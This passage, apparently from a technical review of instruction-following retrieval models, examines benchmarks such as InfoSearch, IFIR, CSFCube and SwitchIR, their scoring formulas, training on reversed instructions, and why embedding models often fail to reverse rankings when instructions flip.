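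The training loss shows why this makes instructions hard to ignore. Suppose that a query has only these two passages, and that a model scores the first one higher by $\delta$. A model that ignores instructions has the same $\delta$ under both, so its total loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\delta/\gamma}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{\delta/\gamma}\right)\ \geq\ 2\log 2\approx 1.39,$$

where $\gamma$ is the temperature, as before. The total is lowest when $\delta$ is 0, meaning that the model has no preference between the passages. Any fixed preference, such as a dislike of GPT-4o's style, only makes the loss larger. A model that uses the instruction can change the sign of $\delta$ and bring both terms close to zero. With just the original instruction, only the first term would be there, and a strong fixed preference could bring it close to zero.

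Zeng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. These are the results for their main model, which has 305 million parameters.

| Training data | Examples | FollowIR ranking quality | FollowIR p-MRR | InfoSearch length p-MRR | InfoSearch keyword p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 480,000 | 21.3 | +5.2 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Half original, half opposite | 480,000 | 19.7 | +7.6 | +9.0 | +5.6 |
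| Half original, half without instructions | 880,000 | 20.9 | +5.3 | −23.2 | −49.7 |
| Half original, half opposite | 880,000 | 21.4 | +8.3 | +31.9 | +12.1 |

At both sizes, the model trained on opposite instructions had the higher p-MRR on every test. A second base model showed the same pattern. Its FollowIR p-MRR rose from 9.4 to 11.5 on the smaller set and from 8.8 to 13.9 on the larger one.

On the smaller set, the improvement came with a 1.6-point loss in ranking quality. Zeng and colleagues think this is because half of the examples reused queries and passages from the other half, so the model trained on less varied material. The loss disappeared on the larger set.

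### Mixing in data without instructions

Adding 440,000 examples without instructions did little harm on FollowIR, but p-MRR on InfoSearch was strongly negative, as the third row of the table shows. The second base model did even worse on keywords, at −62.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to dilution. An example without an instruction rewards the model for matching the query, and when half of the data is like this, it can outweigh what the model learns from the other half. But a model that had stopped using instructions would score about 0. A score of −50 means that the documents moved far in the wrong direction, so the model was still reacting to the instructions. It may have gone back to treating them as extra search terms, though the experiment doesn't test this.

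Promptriever was also trained on an equal mix of examples with and without instructions, and it scored +11.2 on FollowIR. Mixed data therefore doesn't prevent a retriever from learning to follow instructions like FollowIR's. The harm from mixing seems to depend on the kind of instruction, and perhaps also on the model, since Promptriever has more than 20 times as many parameters as Zeng and colleagues' main model.

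### Task-level instructions that change the answer

A task-level instruction can also change which text is correct for a query. When Myntti and colleagues trained a model to deal with paraphrases, they used each of 75,018 questions twice, once with an instruction to find the answer and once with an instruction to find text of similar meaning. The question alone didn't determine which text was correct, so the model had to use the instruction.

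Performance improved most with the instructions used in training, but it also improved substantially with other instructions that suited the task. So the model had learned something about what such instructions mean, and not just to recognise particular sentences. Even with the best instruction, though, it didn't always rank the answer above the paraphrase.

This suggests that scope isn't the main weakness of ordinary task-level training. Most of it pairs each query with only one task, so the instruction never changes the right answer for that query. Per-query instructions have the same weakness if the right answers in training don't depend on them. They do offer more variety, which matters because users differ in many ways and two tasks can teach a model only one distinction.

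### GEM

Shen and Macdonald's GEM (August 2026) uses a prompt to have the model identify the intent behind a search and list what would make a document relevant. GEM's vector then represents both the query and this short analysis.

To train it, Shen and Macdonald had the base model write eight analyses for each query. They discarded any that would make the known correct passage irrelevant, and used one of the rest. For most queries without a detailed instruction, Llama 3.1 then wrote a passage that fitted the analysis and another on a similar topic that didn't. Most queries came from Promptriever's data, and 50,000 harder ones from ReasonIR's.

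| Model | InstructIR average nDCG@10 | InstructIR Robustness@10 | FollowIR p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B as a bi-encoder, on Promptriever's data | 82.0 | 46.2 | +6.8 |
| GEM (also from Qwen3 4B) | 87.5 | 54.8 | +11.7 |
| Promptriever (Llama 2, 7B) | 92.1 | 63.1 | +11.2 |

GEM did better than the bi-encoder built from the same base model on all three scores. It matched Promptriever on FollowIR with about half as many parameters, but scored lower on InstructIR.

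GEM's training data explains only a little of its advantage. When Shen and Macdonald trained the ordinary bi-encoder on the same examples as GEM, it reached a p-MRR of 7.3, below the 9.5 that GEM scored with the analysis turned off. Learning to write the analysis seems to have helped even when the model didn't write one, and writing it helped further.

The harder queries helped only when combined with the analysis. Leaving them out lowered GEM's p-MRR from 11.7 to 8.5, while adding them to the ordinary bi-encoder's training lowered its score from 6.8 to 5.9. Shen and Macdonald suggest that analysing a hard query produces more complex criteria than analysing a short factual question, which gives the model more to learn from.

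The improvement in Robustness is less certain than the improvement in p-MRR. When Shen and Macdonald gave the writing objective a tenth of its usual weight in training, Robustness fell from 54.8 to 49.2, while p-MRR rose slightly. Versions of GEM built on other small language models had Robustness scores from 48.3 to 59.0. The version with the lowest Robustness had the highest p-MRR, at 12.2.

Shen and Macdonald also give an example in which the preference is part of a short query, "Explain IBS in simple language." They scored two passages about irritable bowel syndrome, one in everyday words and one full of clinical terms. GEM gave the simple passage 0.832 and the clinical one 0.676, while Promptriever gave both 0.430. Shen and Macdonald chose this example, so it doesn't show how often GEM gets such requests right. But it is close to the request for a children's article on climate change,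 and Promptriever didn't score the simple passage higher despite its training on detailed instructions.

Writing the analysis makes searching slower. A query took 2.85 seconds even with a target of only 64 words for the generated text, while an ordinary bi-encoder computes a vector in milliseconds.

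## InfoSearch and IFIR, which test preferences about readers, formats and expert needs

Someone who asks for a simple explanation of IBS cares about a text's style as well as its topic. A patient leaflet and a clinical review can contain the same facts, so a retriever that compares only topics won't reliably rank the leaflet higher. FollowIR rarely tests such preferences, and InstructIR's passages often name the reader they suit.

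InfoSearch, the benchmark from *Beyond Content Relevance*, tests these preferences more directly. Each query usually has two or three documents that answer it and differ in one attribute, such as length or intended audience.

### Six attributes and three conditions

InfoSearch has 600 queries, 100 for each attribute:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Audience | Layperson, expert |
| Keyword | A term from the document, such as "mint" in advice on acne |
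| Format | Stack Overflow post, code snippet, official manual |
| Language | Chinese, English |
| Length | Sentence, paragraph, article |
| Source | Blog, forum post, news article |

Most of the material comes from existing question sets and web searches. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and filled gaps in the documents, for example by rewriting an expert's text for laypeople.

InfoSearch runs every query under three conditions: alone, with an instruction, and with that instruction reversed. For example, the instruction added to "How to Prevent Heart Disease" asks for terms that the general public can understand, and the reversed version asks for something "more technical than layman". There are 1,598 instructions, each with a reversal. Instructed queries average only 14 to 20 words, depending on the attribute, so length can't explain poor results here as it might on InstructIR.

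The reversal helps distinguish understanding an instruction from matching its words. A request for acne advice that mentions mint and a request to avoid the term "mint" both contain the word, so a ranker that matches words will move the mint document up both times. A ranker that follows instructions will move it up for the first request and down for the second.

However, the three conditions differ in more than the preference, because the instructed version usually rewords the query too. For example, "What helps for acne?" becomes "What treatments are effective for acne?" This can change the ranking even if the model doesn't use the preference.

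### SICR and WISE

Both of InfoSearch's scores follow the document that fits the instruction. Let $R_{\text{ori}}$, $R_{\text{ins}}$ and $R_{\text{rev}}$ be its ranks with the query alone, with the instruction and with the reversed instruction, and let $S$ with the same labels be the relevance scores the model gives it. The Strict Instruction Compliance Ratio (SICR) is the percentage of instructions for which

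$$R_{\text{ins}}<R_{\text{ori}}<R_{\text{rev}}\quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{ins}}>S_{\text{ori}}>S_{\text{rev}}.$$

Suppose the simple text on heart disease ranks fourth with a score of 0.70. The instruction moves it to second with 0.75, and the reversal moves it to ninth with 0.60, so the instruction counts as followed. If the text had risen to second with a score of 0.68, because its competitors' scores fell further, the instruction wouldn't count as followed. Taken literally, the rule also gives no credit when the right document was already first, because its rank can't improve.

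Weighted Instruction Sensitivity Evaluation (WISE) uses only the ranks and gives partial credit. If $R_{\text{ins}}\le R_{\text{ori}}<R_{\text{rev}}$, the model earns a reward:

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R_{\text{ori}}\le N \text{ and } R_{\text{ins}}=1,\\[1ex] \left(1-\dfrac{\sqrt{R_{\text{ori}}-R_{\text{ins}}}}{20}\right)\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{R_{\text{ins}}}} & \text{otherwise, if } R_{\text{ori}}\le 20,\\[2ex] 0.01 & \text{if } R_{\text{ori}}>20,\end{cases}$$

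where $N$ is the number of documents that answer the query alone. In all other cases it gets a penalty:

$$\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } R_{\text{rev}}<R_{\text{ori}}<R_{\text{ins}},\\[1ex] (R_{\text{ori}}-R_{\text{ins}})/R_{\text{ins}} & \text{if } R_{\text{ori}}\le R_{\text{ins}},\\[1ex] (R_{\text{rev}}-R_{\text{ori}})/R_{\text{ori}} & \text{if } R_{\text{rev}}\le R_{\text{ori}}.\end{cases}$$

The final score is the average over all instructions, multiplied by 100. These examples use $N=3$:

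| Rank with query alone | With instruction | Reversed | WISE | Meets SICR's rank conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | +1.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | +0.67 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | +0.64 | Yes |
| 30 | 5 | 40 | +0.01 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −0.50 | No |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1.00 | No |

In the sixth row, the document rises under both instructions, as it might with a word matcher. The last row gets the full penalty although the document moved by only one place each time. A climb from sixth to second scores slightly lower than one from third to second, although InfoSearch's designers say they wanted to reward larger improvements more.

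### Results by attribute and kind of model

The table gives WISE scores. Point-wise rerankers evaluate one document at a time, and list-wise rerankers order a group of documents together.

| | INSTRUCTOR-XL | E5-Mistral | GritLM | Mistral-7B-Instruct | FollowIR-7B | RankZephyr | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Bi-encoder | Bi-encoder | Bi-encoder | Point-wise | Point-wise | List-wise | List-wise |
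| Audience | −27.7 | −7.3 | −3.4 | −8.9 | −2.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Keyword | −34.7 | −44.5 | 6.8 | 34.5 | 47.7 | 53.9 | 63.0 |
| Format | −30.5 | −19.9 | −36.0 | −9.3 | −2.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 |
| Language | −20.5 | 0.1 | −6.7 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 53.1 |
| Length | −35.5 | −13.4 | −25.8 | −12.6 | −2.6 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Source | −29.8 | −13.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 18.8 | −0.3 | 45.2 |
| Average | −29.8 | −16.3 | −11.1 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 33.5 |

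Every bi-encoder had a negative average, and GritLM's was the best. Tuning on task descriptions brought no clear benefit. Bi-encoders tuned this way scored between −11 and −39, while E5-large-v2, which was not, scored −23. The rerankers did better, but their task was easier because they only reordered the top 100 documents from E5-Mistral, while the bi-encoders searched the whole collection.

SICR also put GPT-4o first, at 32.1. GritLM scored 6.9 and INSTRUCTOR-XL 2.7. BM25 scored zero on every attribute.

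FollowIR-7B scored higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model it came from, so training on TREC narratives seems to have helped with some other kinds of preferences. More than half of the gain came from preferences about keywords and source. On audience, format and length, it scored only slightly below zero, about what a reranker that ignored those preferences would get.

GPT-4o followed instructions about keywords and language fairly well but barely responded to those about audience. Given only the query, it ranked one of the two suitable documents first 89% of the time, so if it ignored the audience instruction, it would rank the right one first about 44% of the time. With the instruction, it did so 49% of the time, compared with 76% for language.

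That doesn't make audience especially hard to judge. In November 2026, *Every Clause Counts* introduced DMReranker, which scored 52.1 on audience and 50.9 on average without training for the task. One language model splits the request into a topic and separate conditions. A second, with 9 billion parameters, estimates the probabilities that a document is useful for the topic and that it meets each condition, and the program multiplies them. A technical article with probabilities of 0.95 for the topic and 0.10 for suiting a general audience gets 0.095, while a simple one with 0.85 and 0.90 gets 0.765.

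On a sample of 300 instructions, the same 9-billion-parameter model had an average WISE of 32.9 when it answered a single question about the whole request and 47.6 in the split version. The largest gains were on audience and format. However, DMReranker's designers wrote their list of attributes with InfoSearch in mind, so the system might do less well on preferences that the list leaves out.

DMReranker also shows a weakness in SICR. It multiplies a document's score by a probability, which can't raise the score, so the simple article falls from 0.85 to 0.765 when the user asks for simplicity. SICR counts this drop as a failure even though the article moves to the top. As a result, DMReranker's SICR was 19.2 with its raw scores and 67.0 with scores based on rank. InfoSearch's documentation doesn't explain how list-wise rerankers such as GPT-4o got their scores, so comparisons of SICR between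 different kinds of model aren't reliable.

### IFIR's expert requests

InfoSearch's preferences are simple enough to state in a sentence. *IFIR* (Song, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around longer requests from people such as lawyers and doctors. About 70% of its 2,426 examples concern personal finance, and the rest are split fairly evenly among law, healthcare and scientific literature. GPT-4o wrote most of the instructions from existing search queries, and people with training in each field reviewed them.

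Four of the source datasets have three levels of instruction:

| Field | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A request for financial suggestions | Age, job and finances | Financial goals |
| Law | A request for similar cases | Which side the case should favour | Details of the current case |
| Healthcare | A patient's disease and gene variant | Age and gender | Treatment and family history |
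| Science | A request for evidence on a claim | Whether it should support or contradict the claim | Research topic and aims |

Outside healthcare, Level 1 instructions are task-level, since one like "Please help me find the relevant legal cases" would suit every query in its dataset. At Level 3, a finance instruction might describe the user as a 40-year-old accountant with moderate savings who wants a tax-efficient structure for a side business.

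GPT-4o chose the correct passages for each instruction from those already marked as relevant to the original query, and human annotators reviewed its choices. Any passage not already marked as relevant counts as wrong, even if it fits the instruction perfectly.

### INSTFOL

Song and colleagues introduced a second score, INSTFOL, that doesn't depend on these labels. A retriever searches once with the query alone and once with the instruction added. GPT-4o-mini then rates how well each of the top 20 passages from both searches meets the instruction. In the legal version, a passage gets 1 for a similar case, 2 if the case also favours the right side, and 3 if it meets the detailed requirements too. If $S_q$ is the average rating without the instruction and $S_{\text{inst}}$ the average with it, then

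$$\text{INSTFOL}=\frac{S_{\text{inst}}-S_q}{3-S_q},$$

usually multiplied by 100. A rise from 1.2 to 1.5 gives 0.3/1.8, or about 17. The same rise from 2.4 to 2.7 gives 50, because less room for improvement was left. Song and colleagues intended the score to stay between −100 and 100, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A fall from 2.4 to 1.2 would give −200.

To check the judge, experts rated 400 pairs of requests and passages, with one expert for each pair. Their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.704, which is fairly strong, but the model's ratings account for only about half of the variation in the experts'. The check also used GPT-4o and a scale from 1 to 5, while INSTFOL uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini and, in the legal prompt, a scale from 0 to 3. It tested ratings of single passages, whereas an INSTFOL score depends on the difference between two averages. Averaging reduces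 random errors, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as higher ratings for passages that repeat the user's words.

### How results change as requests become more specific

These are the results for finance, with nDCG@20 multiplied by 100:

| Retriever | nDCG@20, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | INSTFOL, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 23.9 | −3.8 | −2.5 | +9.5 |
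| GTR-XL | 53.0 | 36.6 | 41.3 | −4.5 | −10.6 | +0.5 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | 55.8 | 43.5 | 44.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 | +5.7 |
| GritLM | 70.5 | 59.4 | 58.1 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +7.3 |
| Promptriever | 16.4 | 14.4 | 37.7 | −2.4 | +2.2 | +27.1 |

Ranking quality fell after Level 1 for most retrievers. The fall was steepest in law, where GritLM's score dropped from 18.5 to 1.4 once the user needed a case that favoured one side. None of the 15 retrievers scored above 7 in law at Level 2 or 3. Part of the decline would happen to any retriever, because fewer passages meet a stricter request.

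INSTFOL shows the opposite trend in finance, where scores are highest at Level 3. But BM25, which only matches words, improved more than GritLM there. As Song and colleagues point out, a detailed request contains more clues about the topic. A higher INSTFOL therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a retriever has taken the user's situation into account.

Promptriever had the highest average INSTFOL, at 8.0, followed by GritLM at 3.1. Song and colleagues attribute this to its training on per-query instructions, and its large gains at Level 3 in finance, healthcare and science fit that explanation. But its ranking quality at Level 1 was poor, so some of the gain may come from the instruction helping it find the right topic. Its average nDCG was 32, compared with 51 for GritLM.

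INSTRUCTOR and GTR had nearly the same average nDCG, but their results differed by field. At all three model sizes, INSTRUCTOR did better than GTR in finance and worse on the set of clinical trials with graded instructions. Task-level tuning seems to have helped with some material without giving INSTRUCTOR a general ability to use expert requests.

Song and colleagues also began the full request with a task description of the kind these models had trained on, such as "Represent the science question for retrieval". The familiar wording did little to help the models with the rest of the request. INSTRUCTOR-XL's average nDCG rose by about 1 point, and GritLM's fell by about 1.

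### Fixed labels and model judges

Fixed labels are easy to reuse and give the same ranking the same score, whoever runs the test. MTEB scores IFIR's set of similar legal cases by nDCG@20, which needs no judge. But labels can miss part of what a user asked for. Some of InfoSearch's instructions about source also ask for the latest information, and the labels don't account for dates. DMReranker took both source and recency into account and had a WISE score of 65.2 on source. It would have scored 67.6 if it had ignored recency.

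A label may also be doubtful. InfoSearch's heart disease text for laypeople explains that glucagon "helps regulate lipid levels and cholesterol synthesis". It is labelled simple because GPT-4 was instructed to make it simple, but a model judge that read the text might label it differently.

A judge model can assess passages that nobody has labelled and give credit for meeting part of a request. This matters for the accountant, whose needs don't reduce to one attribute. But the score depends on the judge's tendencies and can change when the developer updates the model. In IFIR, related models wrote the instructions, helped to label the passages and rated the results, so they may make the same mistakes.

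For simple attributes, the two methods mostly agree. DMReranker's judge gave a probability for each condition, and these probabilities ranked the correct document above one that violated the instruction in 83% of comparisons, and in 90% when the instruction was reversed. IFIR has no similar check of INSTFOL against its labels.

### Whether a vector can hold length or source

A bi-encoder computes each document's vector before it receives the instruction, and ordinary search training does little to make that vector encode the document's length or source. The negative WISE scores fit this explanation. They could also mean that the vectors contain this information but the instruction fails to move the query toward it.

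Myntti and colleagues found that vectors can retain at least some non-topical properties. They asked models to find the translation of an English sentence and added English paraphrases to the collection as distractors. With their best instruction and language, two of the eight models still ranked the translation first about 95% of the time, so their vectors must separate language from meaning.

Distinguishing a question from its answer was harder. Paraphrases of the question cut the success rate of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 72% to 1%. Training with such paraphrases as negatives raised it to 47%, while the same training without them brought no improvement. Training changed both the document and query vectors, so the experiment can't show which had caused the failures. But it does show that the limit came largely from the training rather than from using a single vector. Zeng and colleagues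 likewise taught a bi-encoder to respond to requests about length by training it on opposite instructions.

Length may still be hard for retrievers to judge. Many average the vectors of a text's tokens, which discards the number of tokens. For the smaller retrievers, Song and colleagues also split long documents into windows of 512 tokens and averaged the windows' vectors. A model would have to infer length from other signs, such as how much detail a text contains.

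A text may contain no sign of its source, for example when someone copies a news article without its header. Sources are easier to identify in InfoSearch than on the real web, because the instructions given to GPT-4 for writing a blog post required an author, a date and the word "Blog" under the title.

A search engine can also store such attributes separately. A program can count words, and DMReranker's judge describes each document's audience, format and source once, then reuses the description for every query. This works for preferences that a developer can list in advance. Matching documents to the accountant's combination of savings, job and side business would still require a model that reads them together with the request.

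## CSFCube and SwitchIR, which put competing instructions to the same query

A search engine can label documents by length or audience in advance, but some preferences depend on how two documents relate, so a label on one document can't settle them. For example, a researcher who has found a useful paper might want others that address the same problem, or others that use the same method on a different problem.

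*CSFCube* (Mysore, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2021) is a test collection for this kind of search. Each query pairs the abstract of a research paper with one of three facets: background, method or result. Two annotators with research experience rated how closely each candidate paper matched the abstract in that facet, and a third settled their disagreements. There are 50 queries, with about 125 candidates each.

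For 16 of the abstracts, the annotators rated the same candidates under two facets. For example, a paper about sorting items into a very large number of classes could match one candidate in its background and another in its method. The instructions aren't personal, since the same three would suit any abstract. But they can require different rankings for the same query, so a model can't find the right order from the abstract alone.

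### Relevance and p-MRR on CSFCube

In *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani turned the facets into short instructions and gave them to several models. Each model reordered the top 200 papers from SciNCL, an older retriever for scientific papers that takes no instructions. GPT-4o and the Llama models compared papers two at a time, and the papers that won the most comparisons ranked highest. These are some of the results:

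| Ranker | How it receives the facet | nDCG@20 | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciNCL | Not at all | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| SPECTER2 | Not at all | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| OTAspire | Only the abstract's sentences on that facet | 36.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction | 24.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Instruction | 34.8 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 41.1 | +1.0 |
| GritLM | Instruction | 42.4 | +2.0 |
| Human experts | Annotation guidelines | 77.9 | +25.3 |

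As on FollowIR, p-MRR compares a document's ranks under two instructions. Here it follows the papers that match the abstract in one facet but not in the other, and it is positive if they rank higher when the instruction names the facet they match. (The formula in the paper has two ranks swapped in one line and could never give a positive score, so the results must come from a corrected version.)

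On FollowIR, a model could score well because an edit to the instruction disrupted its ranking. This is less of a risk on CSFCube, where each facet is the right one some of the time. A model that ranked badly whenever the instruction contained the word "method" would gain when background was the right facet but tend to lose when method was.

GritLM and GPT-4o ranked papers clearly better than the older retrievers, and the small difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. But neither changed its ranking much when the facet changed. Llama-3-70B's ranking changed more, although it ranked papers slightly worse than SciNCL, whose list it was reordering.

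### Reading p-MRR against the human score

On a scale that runs to 100, a score of +25.3 looks like a failure, yet it belongs to the experts. Maheshwari and colleagues calculated it from the CSFCube annotations. There are several likely reasons why it is so low:

- The formula makes high scores hard to reach. A document that moves from third place to fourth already scores +25, but to score +90, a document in fifth place would have to fall to 50th.
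- The facets overlap. Papers that address the same problem often use similar methods, so a paper that stops being a good match may still be a fair one.
- The experts disagreed. Before the third annotator stepped in, the correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.45 for background and only 0.31 for method.

GritLM's +2.0 is therefore about 8% of what the experts achieved, rather than 2% of what is possible. That is still very little, since a document that moves from 49th place to 50th scores +2. On relevance, GritLM reached 54% of the experts' score.

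The experts had an advantage because their own ratings went into the answer key. Their score also can't be compared with scores on FollowIR, which uses different documents and instruction changes, so Promptriever's +11.2 there doesn't mean that it follows instructions almost half as well as a person. The p-MRR scores are based on only 16 abstracts, so a gap of a point or two between models may be chance, though a gap of 23 points probably isn't.

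### Changing the wording

Maheshwari and colleagues then varied what they gave GritLM:

| Input | nDCG@20 | p-MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction naming the facet | 42.4 | +2.0 |
| Generic instruction with no facet | 42.1 | +0.2 |
| Long definition of the facet | 41.4 | +2.0 |
| Paraphrases of the short instruction (average of three) | 42.0 | +1.5 |
| Only the abstract's sentences on that facet, plus a short instruction | 38.2 | +5.9 |

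The generic instruction left relevance almost unchanged, so the facet accounts for little of GritLM's lead over the older retrievers. GritLM seems to be better at judging how similar two papers are overall.

Paraphrasing the instructions has little effect, which Maheshwari and colleagues see as good for users, who needn't search for the perfect wording. But paraphrasing would have no effect at all on a ranker that ignored instructions, and GritLM comes close to ignoring them.

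Cutting the abstract down to the relevant sentences gave the largest p-MRR but lowered relevance by 4 points, probably because the remaining sentences lacked context. OTAspire, which works in a similar way, had a higher p-MRR than GritLM or GPT-4o with only 110 million parameters. These results resemble INSTRUCTOR's on InstructIR, where a user's wish had much more effect in the main text than as an instruction.

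A newer retriever gave similar results. In *UniFAR*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added facet instructions to the candidate papers as well as the query, so the document vectors could also change. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's nDCG@10 on CSFCube went from 62.2 to 62.5, and GritLM's from 61.6 to 61.2. They used a different set of candidates, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above. They also didn't measure p-MRR, so the ranking may have changed more than its quality did.

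### SwitchIR's three categories

CSFCube can show that a ranking barely responds to an instruction, but it can't show why. SwitchIR, a benchmark by Wu and Zhang, reduces the problem to one query, two documents, and instructions that call for opposite orders. It has three categories:

| Category | What the instructions reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint Shift | An attribute of the document | For teen users, or for adult users |
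| Explicit Filtering | Which feature to include and which to exclude | Pricing information but no safety warnings, or the other way round |
| Relational Flip | The direction of a relation | A signal causes a response, or the response causes the signal |

In Explicit Filtering and Relational Flip, the opposing instructions contain nearly the same words, so counting shared words doesn't help tell them apart. Relational Flip covers six kinds of relation, including cause and effect, order in time, and who did what to whom.

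The controlled set has 700 groups of this kind, 600 of them Relational Flips. Wu and Zhang wrote its documents from templates. For a realistic set of 140 groups, they had a language model rewrite the material as natural requests and passages, then checked each group. In one of these groups, the query is about an online retailer's review of its holiday season. One instruction is to find the account in which late courier handoffs caused refund requests, and the other is to find the account in which refund requests caused the late handoffs.

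### FlipBoth and ContrastAll

Let $c(i)$ be 1 if the model gives the right document for instruction $i$ a strictly higher score than the wrong one, and 0 otherwise. FlipBoth is the share of groups in which the model is right under both of the main, opposing instructions, $i_1$ and $i_2$:

$$\text{FlipBoth}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} c(i_1)\,c(i_2),$$

where $G$ is the set of groups. ContrastAll also requires the model to be right under every rewording:

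$$\text{ContrastAll}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \prod_{i\in I_g} c(i),$$

where $I_g$ contains all the instructions in the group. In Explicit Filtering and Relational Flip there are four, because each main instruction has one equivalent wording. Constraint Shift has no rewordings, so its two scores are the same.

A ranker that ignores the instruction gives each document the same score under every instruction. If it is right under one instruction, it must be wrong under the opposite one, so one factor in the product is always 0, and it scores 0 on both FlipBoth and ContrastAll. A ranker that guesses at random, independently each time, averages $(1/2)^2=0.25$ on FlipBoth and $(1/2)^4=0.0625$ on ContrastAll.

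A score below chance therefore usually means that a model keeps ranking the same document higher, not that it does the opposite of what the user asked. *NevIR* (2023), a test of negation in search queries, uses the same both-or-nothing scoring because models did this in early trials.

### Results on SwitchIR

The table gives FlipBoth for Constraint Shift and ContrastAll for the rest:

| Model | Constraint Shift | Explicit Filtering | Relational Flip | Relational Flip, realistic set |
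|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| BM25 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| GritLM | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.032 | 0.180 |
| Promptriever | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Average of seven neural retrievers | 0.986 | 0.923 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3 reranker, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
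| Qwen3 reranker, 4 billion parameters | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.292 | 0.470 |

On the realistic set, the seven retrievers averaged 0.943 on Constraint Shift and 0.679 on Explicit Filtering, so the categories kept their order.

Part of the drop from 0.986 to 0.015 comes from the stricter score. Using FlipBoth throughout, the averages on the controlled set are 0.986, 0.949 and 0.214, and the last is still slightly worse than guessing. When a retriever got both main instructions of a Relational Flip right, it seldom got the rewordings right too, which suggests it was often responding to something other than the meaning.

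Reading the query and document together helps the larger reranker do far better than any retriever, but it still failed on more than half of the realistic reversals. The input format made little difference here, though it mattered a lot for INSTRUCTOR. Joining the instruction to the query, rather than using each model's own instruction field, lowered the average on controlled Relational Flips from 0.015 to 0.007.

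The high scores on Constraint Shift call for some caution because the controlled documents include explicit descriptions of their attributes. For example, the one for teenagers includes a statement that it is for teen users. On InfoSearch, where documents seldom name their audience, every bi-encoder had a negative average. BM25's perfect score fell to 0 on the realistic version of Constraint Shift, presumably because the rewritten passages no longer repeat the deciding word. The neural retrievers' scores stayed high, so they can at least recognise an attribute when it is worded differently.

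Explicit Filtering has a similar weakness, because its controlled documents state what they leave out and few real pages do. Promptriever scored 1.000 in this category on both sets, but van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) found in *Reproducing NevIR* that two versions of Promptriever ranked only 18% and 20% of NevIR's pairs correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. GritLM got 39% right, and OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a reranker, got 77%. People had ranked every pair correctly.

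### When a ranking reverses

Wu and Zhang explain the failures with some simple arithmetic. Take the earlier query about forests and climate, with one document for each direction, and suppose that a retriever gives these scores:

| Instruction | Document on forests affecting climate | Document on climate affecting forests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do forests affect climate? | 0.82 | 0.76 | +0.06 |
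| How does climate affect forests? | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

The average difference, 0.04, is the model's standing preference for the first document, $b$. Half of the change between the rows, 0.02, is its response to the instruction, $r$. The right document leads by $r+b$ under the first instruction and by $r-b$ under the second. Both are positive only if

$$r>|b|.$$

In this example, the response goes in the right direction but is too small, and the first document wins both times.

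For a bi-encoder, the two quantities are

$$b=\mu^{T}\Delta_y,\qquad r=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_x^{T}\Delta_y,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the two query vectors, $\Delta_x$ is the difference between them, and $\Delta_y$ is the difference between the document vectors. Moving the documents further apart along the same line wouldn't help, because it would enlarge $b$ and $r$ equally. The instruction has to move the query further along that line, or the standing preference has to shrink.

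The condition $r>|b|$ follows from the definitions, so the empirical finding is how often models fail to meet it and in what way. Wu and Zhang measured this for GritLM and three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. On the realistic set, the response was large enough in 14% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. The most common failure was a response in the right direction that was too weak, which occurred in 46% to 59% of cases.

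On the controlled set, which uses templated text, every retriever's response went in the wrong direction or was zero more often than it was too weak. The response was large enough in at most 25.5% of cases and too weak in at most 36.9%, so for every model it went in the wrong direction or was zero in at least 37.6%. These figures don't support Wu and Zhang's claim that weak responses are the main failure on both sets.

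A method from *NSFL* (2026) fits the explanation based on weak responses. It doubles each document's score for the negated query, then subtracts the document's score for the query without the negation. By the arithmetic above, this leaves $b$ unchanged and triples $r$ for the negated query. The method raised the share of NevIR pairs with both queries right by 19 to 25 percentage points, without any retraining. But it requires the opposite of the user's query, which a search engine normally doesn't have.

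### Fine-tuning on reversals

Wu and Zhang also fine-tuned two Qwen3-Embedding models on controlled Relational Flips. Each document was the right answer to one instruction and the wrong answer to the opposite instruction, as in the dual-view training described earlier.

After training on 70 groups from a single kind of relation, the 4-billion-parameter model had a ContrastAll of 99% on new examples of that relation but only 28% on the other five. It had learned to handle "causes", say, without learning much about direction in general. Training on five kinds of relation and testing on the sixth worked much better for the larger model:

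| Model | Controlled, before | Controlled, after | Realistic, before | Realistic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.0% | 35.7% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0% | 92.5% | 9.9% | 70.1% |

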